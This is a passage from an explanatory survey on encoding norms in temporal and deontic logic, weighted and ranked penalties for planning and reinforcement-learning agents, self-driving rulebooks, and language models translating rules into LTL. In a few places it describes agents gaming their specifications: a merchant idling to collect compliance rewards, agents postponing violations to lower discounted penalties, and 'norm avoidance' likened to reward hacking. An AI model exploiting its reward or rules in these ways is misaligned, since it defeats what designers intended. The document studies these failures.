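Every run fits exactly one formula. If the company ever collects medical information without an order, the run is violating, and the other two formulas are false. If it never does, the verdict depends on the personal information. A run with no illegal collection is fully compliant. A run with some illegal collections is weakly compliant if destruction follows each of them, and otherwise violating. Here are the verdicts on some short traces, with all propositions false after the steps shown:

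| Trace | Verdict |
|---|---|
| {order, personal, medical} | Fully compliant |
| { }, {order, personal} | Fully compliant |
| {personal}, {destroy} | Weakly compliant |
| {personal}, {personal}, {personal}, {destroy} | Weakly compliant |
| {personal}, {destroy}, {personal} | Violating |
| {personal, medical}, {destroy} | Violating |

The last trace caused the paradox. In the fourth trace, one act of destruction compensates for three earlier collections, just as one answer could serve several requests. This is right if the company deletes all the data it holds, but wrong if it deletes only one file. A company that collects data illegally every morning and wipes its disks every night is weakly compliant forever.

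The formulas also leave out the condition that the company must not access the information before destroying it. Alechina and colleagues suggest expressing this condition as ¬read U destroyed, and remark that a real law would set a time limit. Without a time limit, no finite observation can show that a company has failed to destroy what it collected.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He conceded that his paradox affects only one formalisation, and that someone could work out all the lawful paths through a system and then write a formula that fits them. But he considered this useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and checking the system against a formula derived from its own lawful paths would teach them nothing.

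The second half of this objection does not apply to the three formulas, which come from the text of the act. They can be checked against any company's records, and the result may be surprising. The first half does apply, because section 3 refers to a permission and a person had to work out that only a court order can give it. If parliament amends section 1 so that written consent also makes collection lawful, the effect of section 3 changes automatically, since it refers to whatever section 1 permits. In the formulas, somebody has to replace every "order" with "order ∨ consent". A proposition "mayCollect" in the labels would avoid that, but the labelling function would then have to contain the legal reasoning.

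A planner can still work out which actions are permitted. An action is permitted if at least one compliant path continues with it, so permission depends on the set of compliant paths and cannot be determined from a single path.

Governatori and Hashmi (2015), in *No Time for Compliance*, made a similar case against temporal logic for checking business processes. After the reply, ACSW's *Professor Guido Governatori*, a talk announcement from 2017 or later, still repeated the claim that temporal logic is unsuitable for real norms. Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018) set the question aside in *Evaluating Compliance*. They call a trace compliant if it satisfies the formula, and state that they ignore obligations, duties and powers.

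### Can any formula mean "ought"?

Neufeld and colleagues separate two aims that participants in the dispute had conflated. The first is to find an LTL formula that means "p is obligatory when q", which they argue is impossible. The second is to find a compliance specification, a formula that only has to be true of the compliant paths and false of the rest. For a single duty to do p whenever q, this formula is G(q → p).

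Their impossibility proof starts from the assumption that some formula φ means "p is obligatory when q" and is true of exactly the paths that comply with this duty. It then derives a contradiction:

1. Take a path that complies with the duty. φ is true of it.
2. Since φ means that p is obligatory when q, ¬φ means that p is not obligatory when q.
3. That is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so the path complies with it.
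4. ¬φ is therefore true of the path as well, which is impossible.

The last step of the proof is weak. The assumption equates truth with compliance only for the duty, but this step also equates them for the duty's negation. Without this extension there is no contradiction, because G(q → p) is true of exactly the compliant paths and its negation, F(q ∧ ¬p), is true of exactly the violating ones.

But F(q ∧ ¬p) means that somebody violated the duty, whereas "p is not obligatory when q" means that there was no duty to violate. So G(q → p) cannot mean that p is obligatory when q, and the proof's conclusion holds for this formula even without the doubtful step.

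If the labels record only what people do, no LTL formula can express an obligation. Suppose one town requires cyclists to wear helmets and another does not, but every cyclist in both towns wears one. The two towns can produce the same traces, so every LTL formula has the same truth value in both, yet "helmets are obligatory" is true only in the first. A designer can add a proposition "helmetLaw" to the labels, but then that proposition expresses the obligation without any temporal operators.

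### Duties that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone violates another obligation. The standard example, which James Forrester published in 1984, has two norms: do not kill, and if you kill, kill gently. Under these norms, someone who kills has a duty to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so in standard deontic logic it follows that they have a duty to kill, which contradicts the duty not to kill.

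LTL has no such contradiction, but it cannot make both norms count in one compliance specification. Neufeld and colleagues consider two kinds of specification. A path fully complies if it violates no norm. It weakly complies if, for every norm it violates, it obeys another norm that applies in exactly the cases where the violation occurs. (This is a different notion from the weak compliance of an agent that aborts, and here fully compliant paths also count as weakly compliant.)

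| Behaviour | Full compliance: G ¬kill | Weak compliance: G(kill → gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Never kills | true | true |
| Kills, but always gently | false | true |
| Kills cruelly | false | false |

Under full compliance, the second norm has no effect. The specification for both norms, G ¬kill ∧ G(kill → gentle), is equivalent to G ¬kill, because an agent that never kills automatically satisfies the second norm. Weak compliance requires only G(kill → gentle), so the first norm has no effect. An agent that has killed a hundred people gently satisfies this formula just as well as one that has killed nobody.

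Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for any pair of norms with this structure, as long as no other norm conflicts with the pair. The result about weak compliance also requires, among other conditions, that no other norm depends on the first duty being in force. In the privacy act, section 3 does depend on whether section 1 forbids the collection.

They consider weak compliance suitable for a law that allows compensation for a violation, but not for a moral rule, because "if you kill, kill gently" does not permit killing. The three kinds of behaviour in the table can be ranked from best to worst, but a single formula can sort them into only two groups. Using both formulas, with priority given to full compliance, would preserve the ranking. Neufeld and colleagues hope to train agents this way, to aim for full compliance and settle for weak compliance when full compliance is unlikely.

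### The pacifist merchant

Neufeld and colleagues show the effect on behaviour with the merchant from their forest game. Bandits attack the merchant in some parts of the forest. It can fight, negotiate by handing over everything it carries, or try to escape, which always fails in the version they used. A pacifist merchant has two norms: it must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate.

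The map tests both norms. The merchant has to cross one dangerous area to get anywhere, and can later choose between a safe route and a more rewarding one through a second dangerous area. It should therefore negotiate in the first area and avoid the second.

| Method | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | G ¬danger | The merchant cannot leave its home area |
| Weak compliance | G(danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)) | The best path leads through both dangerous areas |
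| Supervisor program | Both norms, checked at every step | The intended behaviour |

The weak specification describes negotiating as "carrying something now, carrying nothing next". Neufeld and colleagues obtained it by deleting the norm against entering dangerous areas and running their synthesis algorithm on the rest. Nothing then discourages the merchant from taking the more rewarding route.

The formula also has side effects. A merchant that enters a dangerous area with nothing to hand over violates it, so the merchant has a reason to pick something up first. The area must also stop counting as dangerous as soon as the bandits have been paid, because otherwise the merchant, still there with nothing left, violates the formula at the next step.

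The supervisor can handle both norms because it recomputes the merchant's duties at each step and chooses the lesser evil if no action complies. However, a theorem prover has to run while the merchant acts, and the supervisor cannot plan ahead to help the merchant avoid violations.

A designer could write the intended rule in LTL as G(danger → unavoidable), together with the rule about negotiating. But whether a danger is unavoidable depends on the other routes, and the merchant's own path contains no information about them. A program would have to examine the map and supply the "unavoidable" label.

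### Exceptions and priorities

Suppose a care robot must stay out of the bedroom unless the patient calls. Later the designer adds that it must stay out even then if the patient is in quarantine, and later still that quarantine does not matter in a fire. The three versions are:

- G(bedroom → call)
- G(bedroom → (call ∧ ¬quarantine))
- G(bedroom → (call ∧ (¬quarantine ∨ fire)))

The designer could have added the quarantine rule as a separate formula, because it only forbids more. The fire rule is an exception, so it has to make more paths compliant. Joining a formula to a list with "and" can only remove compliant paths, so the designer must instead rewrite the norm that the exception applies to.

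Priorities work the same way. If "help someone who has fallen" takes precedence over "stay in the dock while charging", the second norm becomes G((charging ∧ ¬fallen) → docked). A norm that five others override needs five such conditions. Neufeld and colleagues say that writing norms this way is tedious but possible.

The condition has to go inside the G. Governatori turned the ban on collecting personal information into ¬order → G ¬personal, which checks for a court order only once. G(¬order → ¬personal) checks at every step, so a company can collect information once it has an order.

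Defeasible logics let the designer state exceptions separately, because a rule holds unless a stronger rule or an explicit permission defeats it. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) distinguishes weak permission, which is only the absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which a norm grants and which can act as an exception. Rules in the paper's logic can also form chains such as "pay on time, or else pay with interest", where paying with interest is acceptable but not ideal. The synthesis algorithm of Neufeld and colleagues uses a logic of this kind for the legal reasoning and LTL to record the result.

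### Making violations explicit

In the 1950s, the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed reducing obligation to a statement about violations: p is obligatory if, necessarily, failing to do p leads to a violation. "Violation" is an ordinary proposition here, and no separate "ought" is needed. In LTL, a designer can add a proposition "viol" and define it for each norm. For "keep the warning light on while vacuuming", the definition is

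G(viol ↔ (vacuuming ∧ ¬light))

The definition stays true when the robot breaks the rule, whereas G(vacuuming → light) becomes false. The robot complies if G ¬viol holds, meaning that no violation ever occurs. Other norms can also refer to violations. For example, G(viol → X report) requires a report at the step after each violation. But "necessarily" in Anderson's definition of obligation means on every possible path, so a formula about a single path does not fully express it.

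Dignum, Broersen and colleagues apply the idea to deadlines in *Meeting the Deadline*, using the branching-time logic CTL. Under their first definition, an agent has a duty to achieve p before a deadline if, in every possible future, missing the deadline leads to a violation. This has the absurd consequence that an employee who will drink coffee before noon whatever happens has a duty to do so, because she never misses the deadline.

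They repair it by requiring a violation if, and only if, the agent misses the deadline. They also require the deadline to arrive in every possible future. Once the agent misses the deadline, the violation lasts forever, and once the agent meets it, no violation ever follows.

The repaired definition works for a single duty, but not for several duties that share one violation proposition. If a tenant pays her rent on time and then misses the deadline for her tax return, the rent duty requires that there never be a violation afterwards, while the tax duty requires a permanent violation. The two duties therefore cannot both be in force if this can happen.

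Dignum and colleagues would like to give each duty its own violation proposition, since even paying January's rent and paying February's are different duties. But this hides conflicts between norms. If an employee has a duty to pay a conference fee and her employer then bans all such payments, the conflict no longer shows up in the logic, because the two norms have unrelated violation propositions. Permanent violations also fit badly with fines, since paying a fine is meant to settle a violation.

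In *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) classify deadlines partly by whether missing them brings a sanction and whether the duty continues afterwards. Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004) also discuss deadlines in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*.

### Logics with their own "ought"

Another option is to keep obligation and time as separate operators in one logic. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine X and U with an "ought" operator for each agent and operators for what agents bring about. In their models, some of the actions open to an agent at each step are allowed, and the agent ought to see to something if every allowed action ensures it. A borrower's duty to pay interest until she repays the loan can be written, slightly simplified, as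 (O interest) U repaid. The formula describes her duties at each step, so it can be true even if she never pays any interest.

This logic can also describe how duties change. For example, when a customer accepts an offer for a phone, her acceptance obliges her to pay and the seller to hand over the phone. Rong and Ding give a complete set of axioms and prove that the logic is decidable. But they assume that every agent always has at least one allowed action, so the logic rules out situations where everything an agent can do is forbidden.

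DeoTEL, the logic that Soldà and colleagues developed for the quarantine rules discussed earlier, allows some of these situations. It weakens axiom D. The same act may be both obligatory and forbidden, provided that it is settled whether the agent performs it, so that one of the two norms has already been violated. If an agent kills at step 1, DeoTEL gives the following duties in the example of gentle killing:

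| Step | What happens | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Do not kill |
| 1 | The agent kills | Do not kill; kill; kill gently |
| 2 onwards | Nothing | Do not kill |

The strange duty to kill at step 1 comes from the same inference as before, but it no longer makes the norms inconsistent. The prohibition stays in force throughout, so an agent that kills gently still violates it. Neither of the two LTL specifications keeps both norms in force like this.

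The quarantine rules can produce a similar clash. Suppose that people in quarantine must report their status before they test negative, and that anyone who is breaking quarantine must not report it. If a person delays the report until the day of the negative test and breaks quarantine that day, she is both obliged to report and forbidden from reporting. DeoTEL allows this clash as long as it is settled whether she reports.

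It also handles exceptions without rewriting the original norm. For example, the duty to stay in quarantine can be a default, and a separate norm can permit people to leave in an emergency. The permission then overrides the duty until the emergency is over.

DeoTEL also has drawbacks. Deciding whether a set of its formulas is satisfiable is EXPSPACE-complete, which is harder than for LTL. The logic covers only one agent, and Soldà and colleagues left its implementation to future work. In DeoTEL, a duty to pay in cash or by card means that paying in cash is obligatory or paying by card is obligatory. This unusual reading of "or" is meant to block a well-known paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

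A restricted part of DeoTEL that covers all the paper's examples is only PSPACE-complete and can be translated into LTL without a large increase in length. In the translation, "quarantine is obligatory" becomes an atomic proposition separate from "quarantine", and ordinary LTL formulas determine when it is true.

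## What should an agent do when it cannot obey every norm?

A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying a compliance specification cannot choose between policies when that probability is zero for all of them. Suppose a robot must keep the floor clean at every step and never break anything, but a visitor is certain to drop crumbs eventually. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying both norms. A policy of vacuuming promptly and leaving the furniture alone scores the same as one of ignoring the crumbs and breaking the chairs. To prefer the first policy, the planner needs a way to compare policies that all break some norm.

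### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz give each norm a weight w. At every step, the agent chooses an action and whether to keep or suspend each norm for that step. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton reads the new label as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state and the agent incurs a penalty of w.

The automaton for "keep the floor clean at every step" has two states, "no violation yet" and "violated", and it can never leave "violated". If the floor is dirty for three steps, the robot can suspend the norm for those steps, which keeps the automaton in "no violation yet". The norm still applies afterward, and the penalty depends on how long the mess lasted.

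The violation cost of a run is

Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

where γ is a discount factor, 0.99 in the tests. The planner combines the robot's states with the automata for all the norms, finds the accepting end components, and looks for a policy that reaches one of them at the lowest expected cost.

The agent must choose between "keep" and "suspend" before it knows what will happen. If a human drops crumbs just after the robot has chosen "keep", the automaton moves permanently to "violated". After each step, the agent therefore works out which past choices would have carried the lowest penalty, given what it now knows.

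Suspension doesn't work for every norm. The automaton for F docked reaches an accepting state only when the robot docks. If the dock is broken, suspending the norm leaves the automaton in the same state, so there is no accepting end component and the method can't produce a policy. A norm with a deadline avoids this problem because it is a safety property, and its automaton accepts as long as it never enters the "violated" state.

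Earlier planners had also let automata skip steps at a cost, but only for finite traces and for robots whose actions have certain outcomes.

### The vacuum cleaner's choices

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on their simulated vacuum cleaner, with these weights:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to humans while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
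| Do not injure humans or let them be injured | 40,000 |

There are two rooms, and the human moves from one to the other with probability 0.125 at each step. In the simplest test, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't satisfy because the human keeps making messes and the battery runs down. The robot vacuums as long as it can, then docks to recharge, since a flat battery would mean suspending the norm forever.

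In the next test, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, while the penalty for a single step of damage is 200. The robot waits, and meanwhile cleans up any messes in the other room.

Broken glass then replaces the puddle. It damages the robot if the robot vacuums it up, and injures the human whenever they walk in. Leaving the glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it up is 200, so the robot vacuums.

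In the last test, the robot can instead warn the human, who is on the phone. It needs one step to reach them, and they will still be talking with probability 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The robot then leaves the glass where it is and suspends the cleaning norm forever, which costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

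Nearly all of that total comes from the glass left on the floor, and it depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.995, the same calculation gives 3.98 + 200 = 203.98, and the robot would vacuum and damage itself rather than interrupt. Few designers would expect the discount factor to determine whether the robot interrupts.

These tests are a proof of concept. The planner knew all the probabilities, and the researchers chose the weights by hand. The method also takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms. With twenty norms, each ordinary action comes with about a million (2²⁰) combinations of "keep" and "suspend".

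### Discounting, risk and priority

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future penalties to keep the total finite, but they call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. With their numbers, an injury 1,000 steps from now has a penalty of 40,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.7, which is less than the 1.99 for a dirty floor over the next two steps. The alternatives they mention also have problems. A fixed time horizon leaves out everything that happens after it, and averaging the penalty per step over an infinite run gives no weight to anything temporary, even an injury.

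Weights also differ from strict priority, under which no gain on a lower norm can justify any loss on a higher one. The vacuum cleaner's weights come close to strict priority when outcomes are certain and immediate. One injury now carries a penalty of 40,000, while breaking the other three norms at every step for ever carries a penalty of (1 + 5 + 200)/(1 − 0.99) = 20,600. But a 0.1% risk of injury carries an expected penalty of only 40, so the robot would accept that risk to avoid the penalty of 100 for leaving the floor dirty for ever. In principle, the researchers favour ranking the norms first and using weights only among norms of equal or incomparable rank, but their program uses only weights.

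The vacuum cleaner multiplies the penalty for a violation by its probability. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) assumes the worst case instead. For example, an autonomous car should move right to let an emergency vehicle pass (weight 1), but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). If the car doesn't know whether there is a cyclist, the worst-case penalty is 2 for moving right and 1 for staying put, so it stays put. If the probability of a cyclist were 10%, the expected penalty for moving right would be only 0.2, and the car would move if it used the vacuum cleaner's method.

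Engesser and Ciabattoni also show that rewriting the norms can remove this conflict. In their version, the car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. The two norms then never apply at once, so their weights no longer matter.

### Penalties for a learning agent

A learning agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities that the vacuum cleaner's planner relies on. In 2019, Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the restraining bolt, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their bolt is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. At every step where the agent's trace so far satisfies a formula, the agent receives that formula's reward on top of its ordinary rewards.

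Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) found in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* that this can backfire with norms. In the forest game, "Do not take wood from trees" is satisfied whenever the merchant has taken none, so the merchant earns a reward for idling.

In a small version of the game with one tree and one rock, the merchant gets 50 points for each resource it collects and 100 for each one it brings to market, with a discount factor of 0.9. No reward for compliance can make the merchant leave the wood alone without also making it better off staying among the bandits. The reward has to be above 103 for the merchant to leave the wood alone, but once it is above 60, the merchant does better by staying. It tries to escape 15 times, always fails, and collects the reward at every step, which more than makes up for losing 50 points at the end.

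The researchers' "normative restraining bolt" therefore penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. For "p is obligatory when q", it attaches a penalty to F(q ∧ ¬p), which becomes true at the first violation. An agent that does nothing relevant then gains nothing. Three further changes adapt the bolt to norms:

- **Repeated violations.** The automaton resets after each violation, so the agent can incur the penalty again. For duties that last until a deadline, it returns to its previous state, much as under suspension.
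- **Actions.** The automaton reads the agent's action along with the state's label. A norm can then forbid taking wood directly, without describing the forest before and after.
- **Exceptions.** A reward cancels the penalty when an exception applies. Taking wood costs the merchant 100 points, but it gets them back if it was carrying no wood. The original norm stays as it was.

An agent may deliberately create the circumstances in which an exception applies. For example, a merchant that is allowed to take wood only when it carries none could drop its load beside every tree. The game discourages this by punishing the merchant for unloading anywhere but the market. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls exploiting exceptions in this way "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects rewards in ways its designer did not intend.

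### The pacifist merchant again

Separate penalties also solve the problem that a single LTL specification had with contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld and colleagues gave the pacifist merchant a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not handing over its goods during an attack. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant gave up its goods in the dangerous area it was forced to cross and avoided the other one. Without the resets, it would have had no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, since it had already broken the norm against being in one.

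The three kinds of behaviour now have different penalties. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 0 for staying out of danger, 5 for one visit with negotiation, and 125 for one visit without it. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that, for any positive weights, breaking both norms has a higher penalty than breaking only the primary one. The vacuum cleaner's method would rank the behaviours the same way, because it gives each norm its own automaton and weight, although its designers don't discuss contrary-to-duty norms.

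The sizes of the penalties still matter when violations accumulate. With penalties of 5 and 120, twenty visits with negotiation add up to a penalty of 100, so they count as better than a single visit without it. A designer who thinks entering danger is the more serious wrong would need different penalties.

The same technique works for deadlines. With a penalty of 50 for not reaching the market before sunset, the merchant took a shorter and less profitable route. The researchers found all these penalties by trial and error, which gets harder as norms are added and does not guarantee that the agent will put the more important norm first.

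### Ranking the norms and computing the weights

With the "ordered" restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and a program computes the penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning). The aim is a policy that passes a series of filters:

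1. Of all policies, keep those with the lowest expected discounted number of violations of the top norm.
2. Of these, keep those that do best on the second norm, and continue down the list.
3. Of the policies that remain, choose one that earns the most ordinary reward.

To find the penalties, the program computes every policy that is best for some choice of weights. It selects the one that passes the filters, then uses a linear program to find the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others. Every policy that is optimal under these weights provably respects the ranking.

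The guarantee applies to optimal policies, and training may not reach one. It also concerns discounted violations, so an agent can lower its total by postponing them. With a discount factor of 0.9, ten violations 22 steps from now count for slightly less than one violation now.

In the main case study, the merchant's highest-priority norm is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous area. The merchant circles near its home until time runs out if it has only the second norm, but with both norms it crosses the dangerous area it cannot avoid and stays out of the next one.

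The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the less important norm has the larger penalty. This is possible because the merchant's trading rewards already draw it to the market, but also towards the richer, more dangerous route. The weights make up the difference between what the rewards encourage and what the norms require. If the market paid less, these weights might no longer put the norms in the right order, and the designer would have to recompute them, though the ranking and the formulas would stay the same.

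For the pacifist merchant, the program found minimum weights of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 that the researchers had chosen by hand. Both pairs of weights produced the same behaviour. The ranking of the two norms makes no difference here because the merchant can negotiate wherever it can't avoid danger.

The agent learns the value of its actions separately for each norm, so the designer can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero. In a third case study, the permission to take wood when carrying none came into force only after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second, and took no more.

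Even on a small map, the computation for the two norms about the market and danger took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

### The car that never leaves the garage

A strict ranking can also produce absurd behaviour when every useful action carries some risk. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Because any trip carries a small risk of collision, the car never leaves the garage.

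They propose a weaker ranking. A program tries out many combinations of penalties, trains an agent with each, and scores the results with a formula that can be written as

reward/maximum reward + Σᵢ bʳ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (1 − violations of norm i/maximum possible violations)

where r(i) is the rank of norm i, and higher ranks are more important. A very large b gives a strict ranking. With b = 10, the value they used, avoiding 1% of the possible violations of a norm is worth as much as avoiding 10% for a norm one rank lower.

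Choosing b is then a moral decision. Suppose avoiding collisions is the car's only norm, with rank 1, and a trip involves at most one collision. Staying in the garage scores 0 + 10, and making the trip scores 1 + 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a collision. With b = 10, the car drives whenever p is below 10%. To rule out any trip with a collision risk above one in a million, the designer would have to set b to a million.

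Neufeld and colleagues tested the approach on Pac-Man. The player eats pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts, but can eat the ghosts for extra points after swallowing a power pellet. The agents used neural networks trained with two standard methods, DQN and PPO. One norm forbids eating ghosts. A conflicting and more important norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100. A contrary-to-duty norm requires the player to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. Each row of the table averages the results of 20 trained agents, each playing 10,000 games.

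| Norms | Method | Games in which no ghost was eaten in time | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat a ghost in time | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Both | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Both | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Both, and stand still afterwards | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

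The best compromise between the conflicting norms is to eat exactly one ghost, early on. PPO came close, eating more than one ghost in only 5.6% of games. DQN mostly obeyed the less important norm and lost most of its games. It had the same penalties, which the researchers had selected using PPO, so the right penalties aren't enough to produce the right behaviour. Both methods handled the contrary-to-duty norm well, with PPO breaking it 0.003 times per game and DQN never breaking it.

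Two other techniques had published results for simpler norms, and restraining bolts mostly did better. When the player may not eat any ghosts, the other techniques averaged 0.06 and 0.19 violations per game, compared with 0.005 for restraining bolts with PPO and 0.009 with DQN. The other techniques need an abstract model of the game, but the restraining bolts used more training. The researchers had no results from the other techniques for conflicting or contrary-to-duty norms, so they could only compare restraining bolts with agents that had no norms.

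All these agents received a list of useful features, such as the ghosts' positions. Other agents worked from images, and they learned to leave ghosts alone but failed to learn the conflicting norms. The researchers attribute the failure to the delay between missing the chance to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty. Even these agents had the true labels for their norms.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

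Engineers of self-driving cars have developed another way to break rules as little as possible. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach used at nuTonomy, a company that was developing such cars. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. LTL can define a rule, but a rule's score can also measure how serious a violation is. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order that may leave some pairs unranked.

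In a rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When every outcome violates some rule, an agent can still follow the rulebook by choosing the least bad outcome.

Scores matter because a car may have to break a rule for a good reason. If breaking a speed limit scores 1 however long it lasts, a driver who has briefly exceeded the limit has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody brakes as hard as it can. This builds a contrary-to-duty norm, "if you must hit someone, hit them slowly", into the score of a single rule.

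When rules conflict, the agent follows the one with the higher priority. For example, a car will cross a double line if that is the only way to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding collisions ranks higher. If another vehicle is coming the other way, the car cannot avoid a collision. It then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle if avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, because it would be at fault for hitting the oncoming vehicle.

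The designers can also leave two rules unranked. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle closely within its lane, or at a safe distance by crossing the lane boundary. If the rulebook doesn't rank lane keeping against clearance, neither option ranks above the other. A country's regulators can add the missing priority later without changing the existing ones. Adding a new rule is riskier, because it can change the existing order unless it goes at the bottom.

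An agent needs a way to combine the scores of rules that have equal rank. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the largest score. If one trajectory's largest violation of the lane and speed rules is 0.1 and another's is 0.4, the first is better, as long as neither breaks a more important rule.

Weights and strict rankings are both special cases of this approach. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), weighted methods correspond to rules of equal importance, and strict rankings to a rulebook in which every pair of rules is ranked. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses weights to imitate a strict ranking, with a parameter k that makes the lower rules' weights negligible as it grows. For any two decisions, a large enough k produces the same preference as the ranking, but the k required can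 depend on the decisions and may be very large when they differ only slightly on the top rule.

The original rulebooks rank known outcomes, but a driver has to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes. If designers apply a strict ranking to the probability of a collision, the car again stays in the garage, because any drive carries some risk. Before the car can drive, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the formulas for the individual norms don't specify that.

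## Can language models write LTL rules and be held to them?

People make many mistakes when they write an agent's LTL formulas. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can translate an English rule into LTL in seconds. Many of these models now also act on people's behalf, for example by changing bookings or paying refunds, so they need rules to follow too.

### Well formed, equivalent and grounded

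Consider the rule "verify the customer's identity before any refund". Suppose that the shop's software has three propositions: "refund", "verified" and "lookup", which is true when somebody looks up an order. A correct translation is ¬refund W verified. A language model can get it wrong in several ways:

- **The formula is not well formed.** "¬refund W" lacks its second part.
- **The formula means something else.** ¬refund U verified also requires a verification at some point, even if nobody ever asks for a refund.
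- **The propositions are the wrong ones.** ¬refund W lookup has the right structure, but it allows a refund as soon as somebody has looked up an order.

A parser can detect a badly formed formula. A program can detect a wrong meaning only by comparing the formula with a correct one. Spot, a software library for LTL, can check whether two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent, which means that no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ. Matching propositions with the facts a sentence is about is called grounding, and checking it requires knowing what each proposition stands for.

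*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tests each step of the translation separately. A system first replaces each phrase that describes a fact with a placeholder such as prop_1. It then translates the simplified sentence into LTL and matches the placeholders with facts. The paper's benchmark, VLTL-Bench, has sentences about a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. In the warehouse, for instance, a system has to match "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" with deliver(bench, loading_dock).

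The best system, NL2TL, translated every sentence correctly when the placeholders were already in place. With all the steps combined, its success rate fell to 54% for search and rescue, 60% for traffic lights and 46% for the warehouse.

The real loss may be larger. In the warehouse, no method matched all of a sentence's placeholders correctly more than 13% of the time, so it is very unlikely that 46% of the finished formulas were right. The combined figures are almost identical to the share of formulas that correctly classified two example traces, one compliant and one not. Both sets of figures probably measure the same thing, and a formula with a wrong proposition can pass that test by luck.

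The perfect score for translation is also less impressive than it looks, because all the sentences come from 43 templates.

### Why success rates range from 28% to 83%

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, report much lower accuracy. Their system translated requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, and each requirement came with definitions of its propositions. Its outputs were well formed 93.7% of the time but equivalent to the correct formula only 27.8% of the time.

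The system first writes the rule in stilted English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q", which a parser turns into LTL. Spot then rejects any formula that every trace satisfies or that none does. About 86% of the outputs passed all the checks, but more than half of all outputs passed and still had the wrong meaning.

The researchers examined 100 of these undetected mistakes. In 41, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). Another 28 used the wrong temporal operator, most often by confusing U, W and R, and 26 involved wrong propositions or poor grounding. The stilted English is printed without brackets, so "not p and q" could mean either ¬(p ∧ q) or ¬p ∧ q. The software presumably uses brackets, since its repair step can insert missing ones.

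Three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse, with at most 15.4% of their formulas equivalent to the correct one. All three date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

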